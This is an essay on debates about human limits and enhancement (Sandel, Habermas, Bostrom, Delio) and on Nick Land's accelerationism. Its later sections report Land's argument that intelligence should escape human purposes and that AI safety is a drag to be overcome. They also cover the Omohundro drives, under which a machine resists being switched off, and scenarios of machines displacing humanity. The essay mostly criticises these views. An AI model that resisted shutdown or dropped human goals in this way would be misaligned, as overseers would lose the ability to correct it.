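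The claim about responsibility has the most evidence. Crooked Timber's *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), a blog post on the book that grew out of Sandel's essay, gives the example of Down's syndrome. In most rich countries where abortion is legal, having a child with the condition is now usually a choice, even if the parents only chose not to take a test. Other people may start to see the condition as someone's responsibility. This helps Leo's case because it suggests how a society could come to resent certain lives without anyone setting out to rank them. People might tell the parents of a disabled child that they should have known better, and then that they should pay for the care themselves.

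Sandel's claim about solidarity is weaker. A girl whose parents selected her genes for musical talent did no more to earn that talent than a girl who got it by chance, so she would have just as much reason to feel lucky and to share. His argument works better against adults who enhance themselves, though even they would depend on scientists they had never met.

His argument is also limited in scope. Sandel accepts medicine because he thinks that healing a sick child lets her natural abilities flourish and doesn't override them. He would have to say whether a drug against ageing heals people or masters their nature, and the idea of a gift doesn't settle that.

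### Habermas on being the author of one's own life

Sandel worries mostly about how choosing a child's traits affects the parents, while Habermas worries about the child. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), he argues that people can see themselves as free only if they can regard their lives as their own making. It helps that nobody planned the body they start with. A young woman who learned that her parents had selected her genes to make her a mathematician might feel that her life was not fully her own.

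In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Habermas adds that such knowledge could damage the "essentially symmetrical relations between free and equal human beings". Parents have power over small children, but the children normally grow up to be their equals. Habermas fears that a designer and the person designed would never quite be equals, because the designer settled part of what that person is, and the person can never do the same to the designer.

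Bostrom replies that the young woman would have as much choice over her life as if chance had picked her genes. She might have more, since health, intelligence and self-control give people more options than they take away. He also points out that critics in the 1970s wrongly predicted severe psychological harm to children who learned that they were conceived by IVF. He adds that if playing Mozart to pregnant women made their children more musical, nobody would ban it for fear that a child might one day feel "programmed".

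The comparison with test-tube babies is a good reason to doubt Habermas's psychological prediction, which he presents only as something we cannot rule out. The reply about choice does not fully answer him, because someone can have many options and still resent that another person planned them for her. But most of that resentment seems to depend on the parents having a particular career in mind. A child whose parents had only made her resistant to cancer would have little reason to resent them.

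Sandel's point about parents and Habermas's argument both concern designing other people, so neither gives adults a reason to accept their own limits. For example, neither applies to a man of sixty who takes a drug to slow his own ageing.

### Could a posthuman have dignity?

Bostrom wrote his essay mainly against writers who think that going beyond the human would degrade people. Leon Kass, a physician who led President George W. Bush's bioethics council, urged respect for "the special gift that is our own given nature". Bostrom answers that some of nature's gifts are harmful, and that we are wise to refuse ones such as cancer, malaria and dementia. Human nature also makes people susceptible to murder, rape and genocide. Kass predicted that complete technical mastery of human nature would turn people into contented cows, like the inhabitants of Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. But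 Bostrom points out that those characters have a normal lifespan and that their rulers deliberately stunted their minds, which is the opposite of enhancement.

Bostrom then separates two meanings of dignity. It can mean moral status, in particular an inalienable right to a basic level of respect. It can also mean excellence or nobility, which people have to very different degrees. He thinks posthumans could have both.

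The political scientist Francis Fukuyama feared that if people gave up the idea of a special human dignity, some of them might lose the moral status they now have. Bostrom says this assumes that the total amount of moral recognition is fixed, so some can gain it only if others lose it. Western societies have extended full status to women, men without property and non-white people without taking it away from those who already had it. Bostrom sees no reason why they couldn't extend it again, to beings of "flesh or silicon".

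This is a good answer to Fukuyama, and to some extent to Leo. The history shows that a society can add members without demoting the old ones, but not that it will do so when the new members are better at nearly everything. Bostrom thinks posthumans might be morally more excellent than any of us, in which case his second kind of dignity would vary even more than it does now. Everyone would then have to distinguish the two kinds and keep giving equal respect to people they thought much less excellent. Societies manage this today, imperfectly, with people of very different abilities. Bostrom admits that discrimination against or in favour of modified people could become serious, and he proposes social remedies rather than a ban.

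The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* argues that real dignity requires people to accept certain natural necessities, including some that they struggle against. This is plausible for a patient who calmly faces an incurable disease, but if doctors found a cure, refusing it would not make her more dignified.

### The balance between the given and the made

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy objects to remaking human nature as a whole. Drawing on Hannah Arendt, he describes the human condition as a mixture of what people are given, such as birth, death and a body, and what they make, such as cities and laws. In his view, technology that turned everything given into something made would destroy the balance between the two.

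The philosopher Ray Brassier answers Dupuy in "Prometheanism and its Critics" (2014). Brassier uses "Prometheanism", named after the Titan who stole fire for humanity, to mean the view that we have no reason to assume a fixed limit to how far people can transform themselves and their world. He asks what could make any particular balance between what is given and what is made the right one. The balance might express God's purpose if God had made the world, but if nobody made it, the fact that the world exists is no reason to leave it alone. Brassier concludes that Dupuy's objection relies on religious ideas, even though Dupuy presents it as philosophy.

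Dupuy could defend part of his claim without religion. Suppose a woman could choose all her desires. She would still need some desire to guide her choice, and she couldn't have chosen that one in the same way. So people can never make everything about themselves, and a person who tried would lose any basis for choosing. But this shows only that something about a person must be given at each moment, not that it must include the present human body or lifespan, so it doesn't answer Brassier's question about where the balance lies.

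### Is "remain" too small an answer?

Some Catholics also find Leo too protective of humanity as it is. Ilia Delio, a religious sister and theologian who follows the French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, objects to Leo's statement that our duty is to "remain profoundly human". In her National Catholic Reporter column *Teilhard de Chardin points to what Pope Leo missed in 'Magnifica Humanitas'* (Delio, 2026), she argues that "remain" implies a finished human essence, and that Teilhard would have said "become". He saw the human person as the growing tip of an evolution towards greater complexity and consciousness.

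Delio distinguishes transhumanism, which she does not defend, from what she calls Teilhard's ultrahumanism. Transhumanists want to use technology to escape the limits of the individual body, while Teilhard hoped it would join human minds in a richer collective consciousness, which he called the noosphere. She agrees with Leo that finitude is the medium of love. In a longer version, the Center for Christogenesis' *Evolution, Technology, and the Divine Ground*, she says Leo goes wrong when he turns finitude from a condition to embrace into a boundary that nobody may cross. She argues that evolution has always crossed such boundaries, and that humans came from an earlier form of life that surpassed itself.

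Delio is right that accepting finitude doesn't imply that the present human form is final. But that earlier species gave way to us doesn't show that we should give way to something else. Her argument requires evolution to have a direction, and she finds one in Teilhard's belief that all consciousness is converging on Christ, so an unbeliever can use less of her argument than of Leo's.

Delio is also a little unfair to Leo, who does want people to become more than they are. They disagree about where God acts. Leo thinks grace comes to people from beyond their nature, while Delio thinks it works inside evolution and so perhaps through technology as well. She concedes that the same convergence could end in totalitarianism if it lacked a centre of love. Her remedy is a deeper inner life, which would help people resist being absorbed into a mass. It would help less if a company or a government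 controlled the network joining their minds.

### The reversal test

The arguments so far leave it unclear how much limitation is good for people. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) devised a way to challenge people's views on this. They suspect that many people who oppose enhancement have status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one.

Bostrom and Ord cite a survey of electricity customers in California as evidence that the bias is common. One group had much more reliable service than the other, and researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2 per cent preferred their current service and 5.7 per cent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3 per cent preferred their current service and 5.8 per cent chose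 the more reliable option. Most customers probably didn't just happen to have the service that suited them.

The test applies to anything that can vary by degrees. If someone thinks that increasing it would have bad consequences overall, and that decreasing it would too, they have to explain why the present level can't be improved in either direction. If they can't, Bostrom and Ord think we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

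Let *V*(*L*) stand for how good the overall consequences are when healthy people typically live *L* years, and let *L*₀ be the present figure. Anyone who thinks that both a slightly longer and a slightly shorter life would be worse believes that *V* has a peak, or local optimum, at *L*₀. But at most points a smooth curve is either rising, so that a small increase in *L* would help, or falling, so that a small decrease would. Without a special reason, it would be a remarkable coincidence if *L*₀ were exactly at a peak.

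Kass's council came close to taking this test. In its report *Beyond Therapy*, it asked whether too long a life might lose some of its worth, and whether people had therefore already increased longevity too far. It then said that it neither favoured shorter lives nor considered the present average ideal. Bostrom and Ord complain that the council dropped the subject there. If the present length is not ideal and a shorter one would be worse, a somewhat longer life ought to be better, unless the council had another reason against it.

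Bostrom and Ord consider several reasons to keep a human limit where it is. One is that evolution may already have found the best value, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. But evolution favours traits that help people pass on their genes, and the lifespan that does this may not be the one that makes their lives go best. Another reason is that change can be disruptive. Longer lives would upset pensions, careers and inheritance, and a generation of leaders might stay in office for decades longer. Such disruption can justify caution about a sudden change, but average life expectancy in the United States rose by thirty years over the last century, and Americans adapted.

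A third reason is the risk that the losses from a change might be larger than the gains. Bostrom and Ord reply that a change could also turn out better than expected. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to acquire human intelligence. The tribe could have foreseen some of the dangers but not benefits such as music, humour or poetry.

They offer a second version, the double reversal test, which takes all these reasons into account at once. Suppose pollution is about to shorten healthy lives by ten years, and doctors can prevent this with a drug that permanently slows ageing. Most people would want the drug. Years later the pollution clears, so everyone will now live ten years longer than before it came. Hardly anyone would say that people should take up heavy smoking to get back to the old lifespan. But if they accept the longer life, it is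 hard to see why they should have refused the drug if the pollution had never come.

Leo could agree with nearly all of this. He never claims that eighty years is the best length for a life, and he welcomes medicine that relieves suffering. The test is a serious problem for the claim that people live exactly long enough, but he argues that people should accept that they are finite, however long they live.

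### Where the reversal test gives out

The test puts the burden of proof on defenders of the status quo, but it cannot show that a change would be good. Sometimes the defenders can meet that burden. Bostrom and Ord give the example of making everyone four inches taller. This would bring no obvious benefit, and people would have to alter clothes, buildings and vehicles designed for their present height, so leaving height alone is reasonable.

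They also concede that the test is less decisive for large changes. It would be a coincidence if the best lifespan were between 79 and 81 years, but much less of a coincidence if it were between 60 and 1,000. So someone could accept a lifespan ten years longer and still doubt that people should live for 1,000 years.

Mortality itself is a harder case because it isn't obviously a matter of degree. Lifespans vary in length, but a person either will die eventually or won't. It makes no sense to ask someone who thinks an endless life would be meaningless whether they would like people to be more mortal than they are. They must still argue for their claim, but they don't have to explain why the present lifespan is best.

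The test also deals only with consequences, so someone who thinks it is wrong for parents to design their children, whatever the results, can ignore it. Other people pass the test because they want change in the opposite direction. Bostrom and Ord grant that Sandel may be one of them, since he seems to think that parents already have too much influence over what their children are like.

### From human limits to limits on AI

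None of these arguments justifies limits on AI without a further premise about what AI does to people. Even if mortality is necessary for love, a program that reads X-rays leaves everyone mortal. A person could therefore accept everything Leo says about finitude and still want companies to develop AI as fast as they can.

One such premise is that AI will help remove the limits, for instance by finding drugs that stop ageing. But then the objection is to the drugs, which a country could ban without restricting AI.

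A better premise is that AI displaces the practices in which people with limits need one another. Suppose a widower can no longer drive. His daughter used to visit twice a week to do his shopping and keep him company. Now an AI system orders his food, reminds him to take his pills and chats with him in the evening, and she visits once a month. He is as frail as before, but AI has taken away much of the company that his frailty was supposed to make possible. Ending his frailty might even have been better for him, since he could have driven to see her.

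This premise requires evidence but not theology. Delio credits Leo with noticing that people already turn to AI for counsel, companionship and even love. We would still need to know whether AI replaces human company or fills hours that would otherwise be empty, and the answer probably differs between a man with an attentive daughter and a man with no family. Leo also accepts that technology can support care by helping people anticipate and organize things. A system that reminded the daughter to visit would do that. So the premise supports limiting some uses of AI, particularly in the care of children and old people, much more than it supports slowing down AI in general.

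Leo's argument would support more if AI could do most of what people now do for one another. A contributor to The Immanent Frame argues that AI could replace human agency and transform relationships even if transhumanism came to nothing, and that Leo gives this too little attention because he discusses what machines lack mainly to dismiss transhumanists and posthumanists. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) complains more bluntly that Leo fails to take truly transformative AI seriously. If they are right about the technology, Leo has underestimated how far his own argument reaches. People need one another as teachers, doctors and colleagues as well as in sickness, and a machine that did all of these jobs better would weaken many more ties than a shopping assistant does. But if AI filled in a nurse's forms and the hospital kept her on, she could spend more time with her patients.

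Leo's warning about less worthy lives applies more directly to AI. When people measure one another by usefulness, a machine more useful than any of them makes every human life look less worthy, even without human enhancement. An obvious remedy is to stop measuring people that way, and Leo would agree, since he thinks their worth never depended on performance. But if it doesn't, an AI system that outperforms people doesn't surpass them in the way that matters to him, just as chess programs have beaten every human player without making anyone less worthy of respect.

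If AI led to human extinction, all the goods that depend on human limits would be lost too. But anyone who values people can object to extinction, including a transhumanist who sees nothing good in being finite. The argument that limits are good for people matters more when judging a future where everyone survives in comfort and has little reason to ask others for help.

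## Should the growth of intelligence be free of human purposes?

Most people who argue about AI assume that intelligence should serve a purpose that matters to somebody, such as curing a disease or keeping an old man company, but Nick Land thinks that intelligence grows for its own sake. In his view, capitalism is the form this growth has taken so far, and human purposes only slow it down. If he is right, the love and compassion that Leo XIV wants to protect are things one species needed for a while and give a greater intelligence no reason to hold back.

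Few people who build AI systems would put it like this, but Land's arguments are worth examining because he challenges a claim behind much of AI safety. The claim is that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, so its makers must take care to give it a good one.

### Capitalism and AI as one process

In an introduction to accelerationism that Neon Vagabond quotes, Land uses the thermostat and the governor of a steam engine as examples of negative feedback, which corrects drift and keeps a system where it is. A thermostat, for instance, switches the heating off when a room gets too warm. With positive feedback, each change produces more of the same change. Land thinks capitalism works by positive feedback. Firms buy better machines because they would otherwise lose to their rivals, the machines raise profits, and the profits pay for even better machines, without anyone having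 to intend the result.

Land regards this process and artificial intelligence as the same thing. *El capitalismo... ¿cobró conciencia?* (Crónica, 2026) explains that he means markets, finance and technology together form a system that organizes itself, learns and pursues its own expansion, not necessarily that capitalism is conscious as a person is. A market can determine how much copper the world needs, for example, though no trader knows the answer. On this view, AI is both a product that companies sell and the same system getting better at what it already did.

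Crónica traces the idea to Karl Marx, who used the term "general intellect" for a society's accumulated scientific and technical knowledge. Marx expected production to depend more and more on this knowledge and less on wage labour. He thought this would weaken the source of profit and might open the way to a different kind of economy, giving people a chance to free themselves from capital. Land agrees that production will need workers less, but he thinks the general intellect belongs to capital, not humanity, and that capital has a chance to become independent of people.

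In this picture, the Human Security System works like a thermostat. It includes anything that pulls the process back towards human needs, such as labour laws, religious teaching about dignity and the ordinary belief that an economy exists to serve people. Land, who lectured on "human insecurity" in 2015, regards AI safety as the system's latest form. In his view, engineers who try to make a machine share human values, or to make sure someone can switch it off, are correcting the process's drift away from human needs.

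Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) describes the relationship between capitalism, AI and the limits of human agency as Land's central project for three decades. He has changed his mind about a good deal in that time. Rios writes in *Nick Land for A Queer Accelerationism!* (2025) that Land tends to distance himself from the texts he wrote between the late 1980s and the mid-2000s, which he says belong to "another life". So *Meltdown* is not a reliable guide to everything he thinks now.

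The historical claim that capitalism and AI are one process is exaggerated. Governments paid for much of the early work on computers and the internet, mostly for military reasons. Positive feedback also stops when it runs out of fuel, as a forest fire does when it reaches a lake. Compact's *the dialectic of dark enlightenment* objects that accelerationists are "far too optimistic", even when they predict extinction, because they believe that history has a goal and will reach it. This is a fair criticism of Land's forecast, but his arguments about what a very intelligent mind would want don't depend on the forecast.

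### Land's case against orthogonality

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something a being wants for its own sake. For example, a machine far more intelligent than any human could care only about making postage stamps. The thesis matters for safety because, if it is true, nobody can assume that a machine will become kind as it becomes more intelligent.

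Human beings provide some evidence for it. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics 1* points out that the morals of great scientists have varied widely. Darwin was very humanitarian, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun was amoral, and Edison was belligerent in business. But all three had human brains and upbringings, so they differed much less than two machines might.

Land set out most of his case against the thesis in blog posts during the 2010s. Put together, it runs as follows:

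1. Almost any goal gives an intelligent being reasons to stay in existence, gather resources, work efficiently and think creatively.
2. These useful drives are the only real final goals.
3. A mind that uses its intelligence to improve itself will outcompete a mind that uses it for some other fixed end.
4. So human purposes cannot bind advanced intelligence for long.
5. Nothing outside this process could show that they should.

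Bostrom and other defenders of orthogonality accept the first claim, which comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. The stamp-making machine would resist attempts to switch it off, since it can't make stamps when it is off. But these defenders treat survival and resources as instrumental goals, which the machine pursues only to make stamps.

Land goes much further. In a post quoted in Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys*, he claims that Omohundro's drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". His evidence is that terminal values, or final goals, have only ever arisen in nature "through hypertrophy of an instrumental value", meaning the overgrowth of a value that served some other goal. People love sweet food for its own sake, for instance, but evolution gave them the taste because sugar helped their ancestors survive.

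Pollack rightly finds this account of where values come from plausible, but the history of a goal doesn't settle what someone wants now. A mother may love her son because mothers who loved their children left more descendants. But she wants him to be happy, and she would still want that if she learned that he could never have children. People who use contraception also act on desires that evolution gave them, while preventing the reproduction those desires once served. If nature can turn a means into an end, there are ends besides the original drives, and Land himself seems to admit it.

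He could answer that love and the taste for sugar are just overgrown survival drives, and that a cleverer mind would recognize this and lose them. But understanding where a desire came from doesn't usually remove it. For example, biologists who know why sugar tastes good still enjoy it.

It is also hard to see how a mind could have only useful drives. Suppose it must choose between staying safely at its present level of intelligence and risking a change that might double it. Each option satisfies a different drive, so the mind needs a further preference to choose between them. Land thinks the drive towards greater intelligence wins. But then the mind has a final goal, to become as intelligent as possible, which is only one of the goals that Bostrom's thesis allows.

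### Would the self-improving mind win?

The most useful version of Land's argument is about competition. He could concede that a stamp-making superintelligence is possible and still argue that it would lose to its competitors. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* restates this version of his view, and treats self-preservation, gathering resources and growing capability as "what agency becomes under selection". On this view, AI systems may begin with all sorts of goals, but the ones that mostly pursue growth will displace the rest.

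Companies sometimes seem to behave like this. Someone founds a firm because she loves well-made bicycles, and thirty years later its managers care mainly about market share. According to bbnotes' *Book Summaries*, an unsigned set of notes, a seminar of Land's discussed whether the intelligence that emerges in corporations is evidence against treating a system's abilities and goals as separate. The pressure on an institution's original purpose is real, but the purpose sometimes survives. Some universities founded in the Middle Ages still teach students.

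A mind with a fixed goal can also compete by postponing that goal. An investment fund that exists to build hospitals, but reinvests every penny for fifty years before building any, will grow as fast during those years as an equally skilled fund that exists only to grow. Similarly, a machine that wanted to help people could first make itself more intelligent so that it could help them more later. A mind that values self-improvement for its own sake therefore has an advantage only if other minds have to devote resources to their goals along the way.

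Land can fairly reply that the fifty years may never end. If the trustees always face a rival that spends nothing on hospitals, they always have a reason to wait another decade. A machine that cares about people today is also at a disadvantage from the start, because it can't treat them as raw material for fifty years and make it up to them afterwards. So competition could eliminate human purposes even if nobody chose to abandon them.

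This is the part of Land's case that people concerned about safety should take most seriously. It gives them a reason to despair of winning the competition, but also a reason to limit it, for example through an agreement between the leading developers. Whether such an agreement would last is a political question. A single dominant AI system, or a few that cooperated, would not face the same pressure on their goals.

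Land sometimes writes as if there were no such choice because nothing escapes natural selection. But people often change what selection rewards. A tax on pollution makes cleaner factories more profitable without ending competition between them. Negarestani makes this point in his reply to Land, *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (Triple Ampersand, 2025). He draws on the Russian theorist Alexander Bogdanov, who thought that selection happens in every kind of organization and that people can redesign its conditions. Under some conditions, the organizations that coordinate well survive longest. Negarestani thinks Land mistakes one historical form of selection, the market at its crudest, for reality itself.

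### Winning and being right

Even if Land is right that machines devoted to their own improvement would beat all others, it doesn't follow that they should. Japanese knotweed crowds out most other plants in a garden, but gardeners don't conclude that it should. Negarestani puts the objection in terms of selection. Saying that one intelligence outcompetes another describes a result but doesn't justify it.

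He adds that biologists distinguish between a trait that survivors have and a trait that helped them survive. A firm with clever engineers may have won its market because its founder's brother was a minister, but someone who looked only at the winner might credit its intelligence. So even when the most intelligent system wins, we still need to know whether it won because of its intelligence or because it was ruthless, lucky or rich. Prices raise a similar problem. Land treats commercial success as a sign of improvement, but Negarestani replies that price "is a signal, not a reason". A high price for a kidney shows that somebody can pay it and that somebody else badly needs the money.

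Land could say that he isn't justifying anything. He thinks we are entirely products of evolution and cannot judge it from outside. On this reading, he is only predicting what will happen, and people who call it wrong are expressing a preference that evolution gave them.

But if nobody can judge the process, Land can't approve of it either. Pollack argues that if there are purposes beyond nature, intelligence for its own sake may not be the highest of them. If there are none, people are free to choose their own goals, and he might choose to love his neighbour or work for a harmonious society. Neither case gives him a reason to prefer the growth of intelligence to human concerns, which Land calls "monkey business", so he concludes that he is "with the monkeys". Pollack also thinks that only God could provide a purpose that isn't merely chosen, but someone could reject that claim and still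 accept the rest of his reply.

### The obliqueness thesis

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor, who credits Land with inspiring some of her arguments, takes a third position, which she calls the obliqueness thesis. She thinks Land and Bostrom both describe the relation between intelligence and goals too neatly.

Taylor begins with two versions of orthogonality from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The weak version is that an agent could exist with any combination of intelligence and goal. The strong version is that it is also no harder to build an intelligent agent with one goal than with another, apart from any difficulty in working out how to achieve the goal. She contrasts both with "diagonality", a possible version of Land's view in which final goals converge on a single point as intelligence grows. Taylor rejects diagonality and strong orthogonality, and has doubts about weak orthogonality.

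She argues that people express their goals in concepts, and that learning changes those concepts. Suppose a man wants above all to keep the body he was born with, then learns that it replaces most of its atoms over the years. He might decide that he cares about the body's structure, or about his memories, or that the wish made little sense. None of these is quite what he wanted before, and facts about atoms don't determine which he should choose. A machine that learned much more about the world than we have could face this problem with most of the goals we gave it.

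Another argument is that nobody can cleanly separate what an agent believes from what it values just by watching what it does. In standard decision theory, an agent chooses the action *a* that maximizes

Σ *P*(*w*) × *U*(*a*, *w*),

where *P*(*w*) is the probability it gives to each possible state of the world *w*, and *U*(*a*, *w*) is how good it would find the result of *a* in that state. Only the products matter for the choice. If a woman takes an umbrella, she may think there is a one in two chance of rain and mildly dislike getting wet, or think there is a one in ten chance and dislike it five times as much. Her expected loss from going without an umbrella is the same in both cases. More intelligence should change her beliefs about the weather. Taylor thinks that if beliefs and values can stand in for each other like this, it would be surprising if thinking changed only the beliefs.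 She regards this as one of her weaker arguments, reasonably enough, since the woman presumably knows how much she dislikes rain even if an observer can't tell.

Taylor also gives reasons to doubt that all intelligent minds would end up wanting the same thing. Decision theory requires an agent's preferences to be consistent, and an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can lose money by paying for each swap. So a more intelligent agent will probably have more consistent preferences. But two agents with perfectly consistent preferences can still disagree about whether music is better than silence.

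Her view seems closer to the truth than either of the others, though her arguments are informal and she doesn't claim they prove it. Reflection does change what people value. Someone who thinks for a long time about animals may stop eating meat, and it would be strange to say they had merely found a better way to get what they already wanted. But such changes don't all lead to worshipping intelligence.

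If Taylor is right, Land has less reason to be confident about what a superintelligence would want. The same is true of people who hope to give a machine human values once and leave it to carry them out. They would have to consider how those values might change as the machine learned more, and which changes people would accept if they understood them, which makes AI safety both harder and more important.

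### Gandhi and the pill

Land's argument about the "will-to-think" is meant to show that people already accept his conclusion, whether they like it or not. It starts from Yudkowsky's example in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people to die and can foresee what he would do after taking it. Yudkowsky used the example to show that an intelligent being will normally protect its present goals, even if it could easily change them.

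In his essay "Will-to-Think", Land changes the pill so that it makes Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might also lead him to revise his values, perhaps radically, in ways he cannot predict. Gandhi cannot work through the revision beforehand, because he needs the pill to understand it. Land asks, "Is there anything we trust above intelligence" as a guide to doing the right thing? He thinks any answer except "no" is contradictory, because a person who refuses the pill must have thought about it and decided refusing was best, and so relies on the intelligence she refuses to increase. Land adds that such refusals cannot last, since those who refuse will lose to those who accept.

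This is a better example than Yudkowsky's for thinking about AI, because nobody plans to build a machine that wants to murder people. Developers hope to build one that understands more than they do, and they can't be sure what it will value. Many people are also tempted by the pill. Thinking requires risking a change of mind, and more intelligence might be the only way for Gandhi to find out if his present values are mistaken.

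Even so, refusing is not contradictory. A hiker may trust her map more than anything else to get her home without caring about the map more than her home. We can trust intelligence as a guide in the same way. We think about what would be good for our children, our friends or our work, and that thinking matters to us largely because those people and that work matter to us. If a friend offered the hiker a far more detailed map but warned that it might make her forget where she lived, she could reasonably keep the old one.

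Gandhi also can't know whether the pill would change his values by giving him good reasons or by damaging him. Some people become cold or reckless after a brain injury but keep much of their ability to reason. If the pill made Gandhi indifferent to suffering, his new self might defend that indifference brilliantly, but that wouldn't show that his old self had been wrong. He would trust the change more if he could take the pill in small doses, stop after each one and talk to people who had already taken it. Land presents the choice as all or nothing, but Gandhi could look for safer ways to become more intelligent, or first think harder about what makes a change of values an improvement.

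Land's best reply is that growing up is like taking such a pill. An eight-year-old can't predict what she will care about at forty. If she refused to grow up for fear of losing interest in her toys, we would think she was making a mistake. We would be right, but she has evidence that Gandhi lacks. She knows plenty of adults, some of whom love her, and she can see that growing up doesn't usually turn people into monsters. She also changes slowly and remembers at each stage what she cared about before.

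The comparison with AI is weaker still, because Gandhi would take the pill himself. A company that builds a superintelligence creates another mind instead of becoming more intelligent or revising its own values, and it exposes everyone else to whatever that mind decides. A person could gladly take the pill and still think no company had the right to make this choice for others.

None of this shows that people should always keep their present values. Taylor thinks they should trust the values they would have after reflection more than the ones they have now, which is a reasonable view. But her advice depends on the reflection being good, and a process that nobody can follow or check doesn't become good reflection just because it is powerful.

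### Negarestani on positions that shield themselves from reasons

In his reply to Land, written as a talk, Negarestani mainly argues that Land has protected his position from criticism. He says Land treats anyone who objects as a symptom of the Human Security System, a frightened primate defending its species, and so never has to answer an objection. Negarestani doesn't object on behalf of human nature as it stands, since he had already argued in "The Labor of the Inhuman" that taking humanity seriously means being ready to revise it.

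Where Land dismisses an argument by explaining the motive behind it, he makes a serious mistake. A woman whose house stands on a flood plain has a selfish motive for believing that the dam is unsafe, but the dam may still be unsafe. Similarly, a person may fear superintelligence because evolution made her fear death, but her argument for caution may still be sound. Someone could just as easily attribute Land's love of the inhuman to his dislike of liberal democracy, and that would not refute him either.

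Negarestani overstates the charge, however. The arguments about competition and Gandhi's pill are reasons that people can examine and reject. The charge fits better where Negarestani quotes Land as holding that capitalism is in operation when there is "nothing to discuss", and that decisions depend in the end on who survives, not on who has the better case. This distrust of discussion fits the politics associated with him. The Spectator's *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’* notes that people describe Land as a founding member of the Dark Enlightenment, a movement of online right-wingers who are sceptical of liberal democracy.

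The Australian philosopher Vincent Lê defended Land on this point in 2019. According to Negarestani, Lê describes a move from argument to a test that nobody controls, in which "only time will tell" and superior intelligences will filter out human illusions better than reasoning could. Negarestani answers that anyone who says this is giving a reason to accept the test, and so is still relying on reasons. That seems right. The test would also show less than Lê needs, because if machines outlived humanity, that would show that they had survived, but not that human beings had been wrong to want to survive as well.

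Negarestani finds a similar mistake in Land's story about Pythia, a superintelligence named after the priestess at Delphi. Land argues that if everything we want leads through Pythia, then "what we really want is Pythia". Negarestani replies that he needs oxygen to write, but that doesn't mean he really wants oxygen instead of writing. The same confusion makes it easy to move from believing that AI could help with almost every human goal to believing that more AI is itself the goal.

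Negarestani doesn't want human control for its own sake. He still thinks a machine could earn the title "human" and the respect that goes with it. But he regards a system that nobody can question or correct as a ruler, however capable it is. Land's defenders may say this tries to make the future serve the present. Negarestani answers that he wants anyone with power over others to remain open to correction, but doesn't ask future minds to obey our norms.

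This gives a reasonable answer to the section's question. A machine might persuade people that some of their purposes are mistaken, as children sometimes persuade their parents, but that is very different from ignoring those purposes because it can. However, a superintelligence could be so far ahead of us that we couldn't tell a good reason from a clever manipulation. Negarestani doesn't demand that everything be transparent in advance, and he says little about how people could correct a mind they barely understood.

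### Effective accelerationism and thermodynamics

Supporters of effective accelerationism also want intelligence to grow with few restrictions, but they are much more cheerful about it. Two people who used the names "Beff Jezos" and "Bayeslord" on Twitter started the movement in 2022. They based it partly on thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, and spoke of following the "will of the universe". Their argument goes roughly like this:

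1. When energy flows through matter, the matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture and use up more energy.
2. Living things, markets and intelligent machines are increasingly effective arrangements of this sort.
3. So the universe favours the growth of intelligence and civilization.
4. So people ought to speed up that growth and remove what stands in its way.

The physics is less helpful than it sounds. The founders appeal to work by the physicist Jeremy England on how lifelike behaviour might begin in simple matter, and to a theorem that Gavin Crooks proved. Put simply, the theorem compares the probability that a small system follows some path with the probability that it follows the same path backwards:

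*P*(forward) / *P*(backward) = *e*^(Δ*S*/*k*).

Here Δ*S* is the entropy produced along the path, which measures how much energy has spread out into less usable forms, and *k* is a constant. When the path produces a lot of entropy, the ratio is enormous, so the reverse almost never happens. This helps to explain why a dropped egg breaks but doesn't put itself back together. It doesn't imply that eggs tend to fall off tables. The theorem compares a process with its own reversal, but the movement needs a comparison between different futures that physics allows, such as one in which people regulate AI and one in which they don't.

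England's work comes closer to supporting the movement's argument, because he suggests that some systems driven by an outside source of energy will come to absorb that energy more effectively. Whether this happens depends on the system and on how the energy reaches it. This is still far short of a law that favours large civilizations, and even further from one that favours unregulated AI laboratories.

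Even if the universe did have such a tendency, the movement would still have to explain why anyone should help it along. The philosopher David Hume pointed out that writers on morality often move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. For example, bodies tend to break down with age, and thermodynamics is a large part of the reason. Yet many supporters of effective accelerationism hope that AI will cure ageing, and they would reject the idea that they ought to assist ageing because it follows from a tendency of the universe.

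The argument is also unclear about whether people have a choice. Nobody needs to campaign for the growth of intelligence if it is inevitable, as the slogan about the will of the universe suggests. If regulators in Brussels could stop it, then it is not inevitable, and we still have to ask whether they would be right to do so.

A supporter could argue more modestly that civilizations become poor and fragile when they stop growing. People want to live in safe and prosperous ones, so they should welcome technologies that capture more energy. This is a much better argument, and poor countries may well need far more energy than they have. But it depends on what people want, not on entropy, so it supports the growth of AI only as far as that growth serves people. The same is true of the claim that delay causes deaths. Someone who accepts the modest argument can consistently favour a strict rule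 for a dangerous system.

### Did the optimists misread Land?

Lê returned to Land in an essay for the magazine Aeon, which appears as QOSHE's *The no-human future* (2026). He argues that the two groups that now call themselves accelerationists, white supremacists and technologists, both misunderstand where the idea came from. The white supremacists want violence to bring back an old order, while Land has no interest in preserving any human population. The technologists want a better life for everyone. Lê quotes Andreessen's claim in his manifesto that the union of technology and capital is perhaps "the most pro-human thing there is", and contrasts it with what he calls Land's "ecstatic philosophy of human extinction".

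Lê supports this reading by tracing how Land's views developed. Around 1988 Land hoped for a revolution against capitalism, but by 1993 he preferred capitalist technology because he had come to see it as the more destructive force. Lê finds the same motive behind both positions. Land wanted to attack human narcissism, the habit of treating reality as if it revolved around us, and he changed only his opinion about what would attack it best. A machine more intelligent than any person would show how limited human thought is. If Lê is right, Andreessen has borrowed his idea of capitalist technology from a man who admired it because it might destroy the people who depend on it.

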